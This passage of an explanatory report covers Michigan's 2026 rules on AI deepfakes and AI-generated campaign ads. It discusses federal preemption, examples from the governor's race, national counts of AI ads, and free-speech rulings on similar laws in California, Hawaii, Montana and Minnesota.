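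Even if the Legislature's wording covers federal races, federal law may still override it. The Federal Election Campaign Act overrides, or "preempts", state law on many matters of campaign finance in federal elections. Soon after the signing, Elias Law Group warned that there were "material questions" about whether the act preempts Michigan's rules. That argument is easy to make against a state disclaimer requirement for ads that federal law already regulates.

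The department's point about the Campaign Finance Act doesn't affect the deepfake statute, which is part of the Michigan Election Law and expressly defines "election" to include federal elections. A defendant could still argue that federal law preempts the statute, but that argument is harder to make against a ban on deceiving voters than against a rule about what a federal campaign must print on its ads.

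In 2026 Michigan had an open US Senate seat and several contested House races. If the department is right, candidates in those races could run undisclosed AI ads without breaking the ad disclaimer law, but a candidate for county commissioner could not.

### How campaigns used AI in 2026

Most of the prominent AI ads came from the Republican primary for governor. No one disputes that the ad disclaimer law applies to that contest, which is a state race. Aric Nesbitt, the state Senate minority leader, released three entirely AI-generated ads in June, and Bridge Michigan found that all carried the required disclaimers. In one, the Statue of Liberty came to life and appeared to crush New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed as they helped Jocelyn Benson's campaign for governor.

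The Nesbitt video that caused the most trouble showed a tractor heading for Governor Whitmer and attacks on other leading Democrats. Dailey (2026) reported in *Nesbitt AI campaign video showing Whitmer and other top Dems getting attacked* that the state Democratic Party called it "disgusting" and accused Nesbitt of using violent imagery. Days earlier, federal prosecutors had charged a man in Hawaii with threatening to kill Whitmer. On the day Nesbitt posted the video, an appeals court overturned the conviction of a man sentenced over the 2020 plot to kidnap her. Dennis Lennox, a Republican consultant, called the video "an embarrassment". Nesbitt replied that the only thing getting run over was "the Whitmer legacy".

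A disclaimer does not address this sort of complaint. Nobody thought that Nesbitt had really driven a tractor at the governor, and telling viewers that he hadn't does not make the image less threatening. Penelope Tsernoglou, who sponsored the two main laws, said that legislators "hadn't even considered" that AI ads might incite political violence and that she would want to revisit the issue.

Perry Johnson, a businessman in the same primary, published a six-minute online ad in which he chased his rival John James to force him into a debate. It ended with an AI version of Johnson, who is 78, tackling James on a golf course and pulling off James's face to reveal Benson. In another AI video, Johnson accused Benson of profiting from data centres through her husband's work. He was calling for a one-year halt to building data centres, for which AI is a major source of demand.

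Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the US Senate, went viral with an AI image that gave him a much more muscular body, according to Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026). Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* illustrated the spread of AI campaign material with a still from one of his campaign videos. Under the department's reading, Rogers would not have needed a disclaimer even on a paid ad.

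These examples are mostly jokes and may give a misleading picture of how campaigns use AI. John Sellek, who runs a public affairs firm in Lansing, told Bridge Michigan that there had not been many "fully faked" ads and that AI was more often "creeping into" text and graphics. Much of the AI use in Michigan's campaigns probably went unnoticed, because the ad disclaimer law does not cover text and voters are unlikely to spot an AI-generated background or logo.

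### Counting AI ads nationally

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, keeps a national list of ads made or enhanced with AI. The project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 by 4 September, most of them pro-Republican. By mid-October the number had passed 220, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which reported that most of the ads did not tell voters about the AI. Ten days earlier, the project's directors, Ridout and Franz, had said only that "many" ads lacked disclosures, which they blamed on the patchwork of state laws, in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026).

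The count rose by about a third in six weeks, although some of the additions may be older ads that the project had only just identified. The totals are minimums, because a convincing AI-made ad without a disclaimer may never reach the list. Ads with disclaimers are easy to recognise as AI-made, so the true share of undisclosed ads could be higher than the share on the list.

None of this measures compliance in Michigan. An AI-generated ad without a disclosure is legal in a state that doesn't require one, and much of the spending went to federal races, where Michigan's rule is in doubt. A better test would compare similar state races in Michigan and in states without such a law.

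A case in New York suggests that campaigns won't always obey disclosure laws. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a 43-second ad from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, in which AI versions of Mamdani and Governor Kathy Hochul chat in a park. The ad said who had paid for it but never mentioned AI, although New York law requires campaigns to disclose it. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint in August. Nesbitt made the same kind of ad in Michigan and included the disclaimers, but one candidate's compliance isn't much evidence that the law was responsible.

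### Whether the laws make a difference

Matthew Bierlein, the Republican who sponsored the laws' definition of AI, thinks the laws prevented worse uses of AI. He told Jackson about a parody in which AI versions of Republican candidates and insiders made puns on the name of Mike Cox, another candidate for governor. He said the same technology could easily have produced a realistic video of those people saying things that would damage their campaigns.

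A disclosure law could plausibly work this way. A sponsor who must say that the events in a video never happened has little reason to fake a believable confession, but can still make a joke. The disclaimer can even be part of the joke, as it was when Nesbitt had a fake attorney general read it aloud. If so, the law influences what campaigns make, and it could succeed even if viewers ignored the disclaimers.

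But campaigns have other reasons to prefer jokes. A fake confession could cause a scandal for whoever made it, while an absurd video brings free publicity. Nesbitt was at 7% in a poll in May, and Adrian Hemond, a political consultant, told Dailey that the tractor video would probably bring Nesbitt's campaign some attention. The Tunney videos also count against Bierlein's view, because they were the sort of fake that the deepfake statute forbids and it did not prevent them. The statute may deter an established campaign with lawyers and a reputation to protect much more than it deters someone with a disposable Facebook page.

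Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University doubts that laws specific to AI make much difference. He said research shows that voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads. If so, Michigan's detailed rules on disclaimers' letter size and speaking time may do little to inform voters. The disclaimers could still help journalists and rival campaigns, who look at ads more closely and can pass the information on.

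Brennen would prefer rules that apply regardless of the technology. He argued that if the worry is deception, it shouldn't matter whether the fake came from AI, Photoshop or an actor. Michigan's House passed a deepfake bill much closer to that idea in 2023, before the Senate limited the crime to AI. The Brink complaint shows the drawback of that limit, because the bureau was asked to find out which software had put a picture on a folder, even though a viewer would see the same false image either way.

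## Free-speech objections and the fate of similar laws in other states

Michigan was the fifth state to pass an election-deepfake law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026. Michigan is among the 28 that require disclosure. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, ban some deepfakes even if they carry a disclaimer.

Totals like these depend on the date and on whether they include laws that regulate only paid ads or laws that a judge has blocked but that remain on the books. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Political Deepfakes and Elections* put the number at 20 at the end of 2024, with two states banning even fakes that carried a disclaimer.

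### The objections and the replies

The First Amendment gives its strongest protection to speech about candidates and public issues, and speech does not lose that protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had been convicted of lying about receiving the Medal of Honor. States can still punish certain lies, such as defamation and fraud, but those usually involve actual harm, so a deepfake law that applies when harm is only likely goes further.

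Defenders reply that a deepfake is worse than an ordinary lie because it fakes the evidence people would use to check a claim. California compared its law to the rules on defamation and fraud. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group supporting the state, compared the law to laws against impersonating officials but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

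A law that regulates speech by its content must normally pass strict scrutiny, which means the state has to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. States easily meet the first requirement. Even the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), a conservative law firm that represents opponents of several deepfake laws, wrote in a brief against Montana's law that everyone accepts election integrity as a compelling interest.

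The argument is therefore mostly about alternatives to these laws. Opponents say that candidates can deny a fake, journalists can expose it and platforms can attach corrections to it. Someone whose reputation suffers can sue for defamation. The state could also teach voters to recognise fakes, or ban only lies about when and where to vote.

Defenders answer that a fake spreads faster than its correction and stays in people's minds. This argument is strongest for a fake released just before an election, but the deepfake laws that courts have reviewed apply for at least 60 days. The evidence is also mixed. In a case over Hawaii's law, the state's expert called deepfakes "sticky" and "highly realistic". The plaintiffs' expert said the same arguments apply to written misinformation, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced its spread. Because the state has the burden of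 proof under strict scrutiny, mixed evidence helps the challengers.

Opponents also object to the disclaimers themselves, because the government generally may not dictate what people say and having to announce that a video is fake may ruin a satirist's joke. Janet Ellis, the state senator who sponsored Montana's law, gave the usual reply in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026), saying that the law doesn't stop anyone from publishing and "just requires disclosure". The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, defended such requirements as common sense, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

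Criminal penalties make both problems worse, because people who fear jail will avoid lawful speech that is close to what the law prohibits. Defenders can answer that prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and that a small fine would not deter a rich campaign. But an investigation can damage a campaign long before trial.

Scott Babwah Brennen argues that the rules should treat AI, Photoshop and actors alike, and a similar argument can be made in court. If a law bans a lie made with AI but allows the same lie made without it, a judge may doubt that the law serves its stated purpose. Defenders can reply that AI has made convincing fakes cheap to produce, and that the Supreme Court doesn't require a state to tackle a whole problem at once. A law covering every technique would also restrict more speech, so Brennen's proposal might be better policy but harder to defend in court.

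### How courts have ruled

None of the states below has yet won a ruling that its law is constitutional. Ohio's law covered false campaign statements in general, and the others concern deepfakes.

| Law | Knowledge or intent required | When it applies | Does a disclaimer make distribution lawful? | Latest known ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, false statements | Knowledge or reckless disregard of falsity | During campaigns | No | Appeals court struck it down, 2016 |
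| California, AB 2839 | Knowing distribution, with malice | 120 days before an election to 60 days after | Only for satire and candidates' fakes of themselves | Judge permanently barred enforcement against the plaintiffs, August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Recklessness | February to the general election in even years | Yes | Judge struck it down, January 2026 |
| Montana, SB 25 | Intent to injure a candidate or party, or to deceive a voter | 60 days | Yes | Judge temporarily barred enforcement against the plaintiffs, September 2026 |
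| Minnesota, section 609.771 | Knew or should have known, and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result | 90 days before an election, plus other periods | No | Courts refused a preliminary injunction but have not decided whether the law is constitutional |
| Michigan, section 932f | Knowledge, and intent to harm a candidate and deceive voters | 90 days before an election | Yes | None |

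The Ohio case matters most for Michigan because the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided it, also covers Michigan. In 2010 Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned billboards accusing Representative Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the group could challenge Ohio's law, and the Sixth Circuit struck it down in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016).

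The court accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but found that the law served it badly. The commission might not decide a case until after the vote, when the accusation had done its damage. Ohio did not screen out frivolous complaints before a hearing. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and applied to businesses that only carried a message, such as billboard companies.

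Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, brought the first California case. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign ad, labeled as parody, that used an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice. Elon Musk reposted it without saying it was parody, and Newsom cited that post when he signed AB 2839. Kohls sued the same day. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert later joined the case.

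Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and ruled for the plaintiffs in August 2025. He found that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that could harm a candidate but allowed ones that could help. It also treated some speakers, such as broadcasters, more leniently. Anyone who received a fake could sue, whether or not it had hurt them. He also found that the state had not shown that fact-checking, education or existing laws would fail.

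Mendez also found the law too vague, since the same video might repel one voter and attract another. When he asked whether the law covered the Harris parody, the state's lawyer took no position. California exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke", and the required lettering would often have filled the whole screen.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez also struck down California's AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove certain deepfakes. Legal Newsline noted that he did so without deciding the First Amendment arguments. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that a separate state law requiring candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their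 ads stayed in force after the October 2024 order.

Hawaii's law was closer to Michigan's because it let anyone distribute a fake that carried a disclaimer. A video needed the disclaimer throughout, an audio clip needed it at the beginning and end, and an edited clip also had to cite its original source. But the state had to prove only that a distributor had recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes.

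Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, in another suit by the Babylon Bee. Extracts in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, show that the case was decided largely on whether the state had alternatives to restricting speech. Hawaii's own expert agreed that better media literacy would help people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that a state can't sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also found the law's "risk" standard too vague, because it left officials to guess what might hurt a candidate.

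The Montana case began with mailers in which Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee used AI to add pride flags and pronoun buttons to photographs of candidates. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who opened investigations. Bartel and the committee sued in May 2026.

Montana's law exempts satire, and just before the August court hearing Gallus concluded that the mailers qualified. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute complained in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) that reaching this conclusion had taken months of proceedings and a federal lawsuit. Judge Susan Watters ruled on 16 September that the promised dismissals did not end the case. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that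 the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored.

Her preliminary injunction protects only Bartel and his committee, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else. She relied on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people outside a case. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order allowed Bartel's committee to run the ads it had planned for the general election.

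Minnesota's law has fared better in court so far, although no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls sued there too, along with Mary Franson, a state representative who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld that decision in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) describes the court's reasons. The law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and the court held that Kohls's videos did not qualify because he labeled them as parody. He therefore lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. Franson had standing because she had shared the video without any such label, but the court refused her an injunction because she had waited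 16 months to challenge the law, which she had voted for.

In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared only in the title, not in the video. The Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case. The case is now on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X Corp., Musk's social media company, according to the institute's page *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, since updated).

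X's suit is also unresolved. In July 2025 the court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). X also argued that Minnesota's law conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Judge Laura Provinzino ruled in December 2025 that X lacked standing to make that argument. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that X had not shown it ever spread deepfakes with the intent the law requires.

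As part of its evidence on counter-speech, Minnesota submitted an expert declaration in which Stanford professor Jeff Hancock argued that free speech could not adequately counter deepfakes. The declaration cited sources that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge excluded it.

### How Michigan's deepfake statute compares

A federal judge in Michigan would probably apply strict scrutiny to the deepfake statute because it regulates speech by subject and covers only fakes intended to harm a candidate. Under the statute, someone may knowingly invent a video of a candidate rescuing a child from a fire, but not one of the candidate starting the fire. Mendez called this kind of distinction viewpoint discrimination. Michigan could answer that defamation law also covers only harmful falsehoods.

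The requirements of knowledge and intent are the statute's best protection against a free-speech challenge. Hawaii punished recklessness, and Minnesota's law covers people who should have known that a clip was fake. Michigan's stricter requirements make its statute closer to a fraud law, although it doesn't require that anyone was deceived. Requiring proof of intent also reduces the vagueness problem, because a person can't commit the crime by misjudging how an audience will react.

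Requiring knowledge of falsity may not be enough to save Michigan's law. In October 2024 Judge Mendez wrote that the First Amendment protects even knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. Other judges may find that too sweeping, since a candidate can win a defamation suit over a knowing lie. Federal trial rulings from California, Hawaii and Montana don't bind Michigan's courts.

The Ohio ruling binds federal trial judges in Michigan, but Michigan's statute avoids several of the faults the Sixth Circuit found. Judges must screen civil complaints for frivolousness. The statute covers only fakes that are reasonably likely to harm a candidate, which excludes trivial falsehoods. A company that carries a clip without knowing it is false doesn't break the law. The statute also bans preliminary injunctions, so a judge can't silence a speaker before deciding the case. A rival can still announce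 a lawsuit or call the police just before an election, and the accusation may do damage whatever the outcome.

The disclaimer option makes Michigan's statute easier to defend than Minnesota's ban, but Hawaii's law offered the same option on nearly the same terms and a court still struck it down. Michigan's rule on text size is slightly milder than Hawaii's, because a video's disclaimer must match the size of most of the other text rather than the largest. But the disclaimer must still stay on screen for the whole video, which is a heavy burden on a short comic clip.

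The lack of an express satire exemption is a related weakness. The Eighth Circuit's ruling would help a comedian who had marked a clip as parody, but the Harris video shows how easily a clip can lose that marking when someone else shares it. An express exemption would give a prosecutor a reason to drop a case early, although Bartel still faced months of uncertainty despite Montana's exemption.

The possible jail and prison terms make the laws more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because a judge may ask why civil remedies would not be enough. Michigan would also have to explain why it didn't try less restrictive measures first. Park noted that Hawaii's legislative history didn't show whether lawmakers had considered any. The published summary of testimony to Michigan's House committee doesn't mention counter-speech or voter education as alternatives.

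Michigan's deepfake statute is more carefully drafted than the laws that lost in court, but it would probably still lose before a judge who reasoned as Judges Mendez and Park did. They held that the state must try less restrictive measures or prove that such measures would fail, and a requirement of intent doesn't meet that burden. Michigan would have a better chance with strong evidence that corrections can't undo the effects of a late deepfake, or with a judge willing to treat the statute as a form of fraud law.

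### Why the ad disclaimer law is safer

Courts are more tolerant of disclosure rules for paid political ads. They usually ask whether such a rule is substantially related to an important government interest, a test known as exacting scrutiny. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court freed corporations to spend on elections but upheld a federal rule requiring certain ads to identify who is responsible for them. Television ads had to include the statement in speech and show it on screen for at least four seconds. Michigan's ad disclaimer law has the same four-second minimum.

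The disclaimer rule for AI-generated ads has other advantages over the deepfake statute because it treats flattering and hostile ads alike, exempts satire and punishes violations with modest civil fines. The rule for recorded phone calls is easier to challenge because it prescribes an exact sentence and a knowing violation can lead to jail.

Voters can judge an ad better if they know who paid for it, but they learn very little from being told that AI generated the sunrise behind a slogan. The required disclaimer can also be false when an ad mixes real and generated material, and a sponsor forced to say something untrue would have a strong objection. The law could also be criticised for favouring some speakers over others, because it exempts utilities and other regulated businesses.

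Mendez's 2025 ruling would threaten Michigan's ad law more seriously if other courts extended it to paid ads. He refused to use the more lenient campaign finance test and said that laws compelling disclosure must pass strict scrutiny. But his case involved satirists, and *Citizens United* is a much closer precedent for ordinary campaign advertising. A court would probably uphold Michigan's ad law in general but might refuse to apply it where the disclaimer would be false or the AI content trivial.

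### No known challenge in Michigan

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit was known to have asked a court to strike down either Michigan law. Few people may be able to challenge the deepfake statute. A satirist who says a video isn't meant to deceive implies that the statute doesn't cover it, so a judge could dismiss the case for lack of standing, as happened to Kohls in Minnesota. A person facing prosecution wouldn't have this problem and could raise the First Amendment as a defence. The case would be heard in state court, which must follow the US Supreme Court but not the Sixth Circuit.

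No known federal law displaces Michigan's AI election rules either. In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, so Michigan's laws remain in force unless Congress or a court intervenes.
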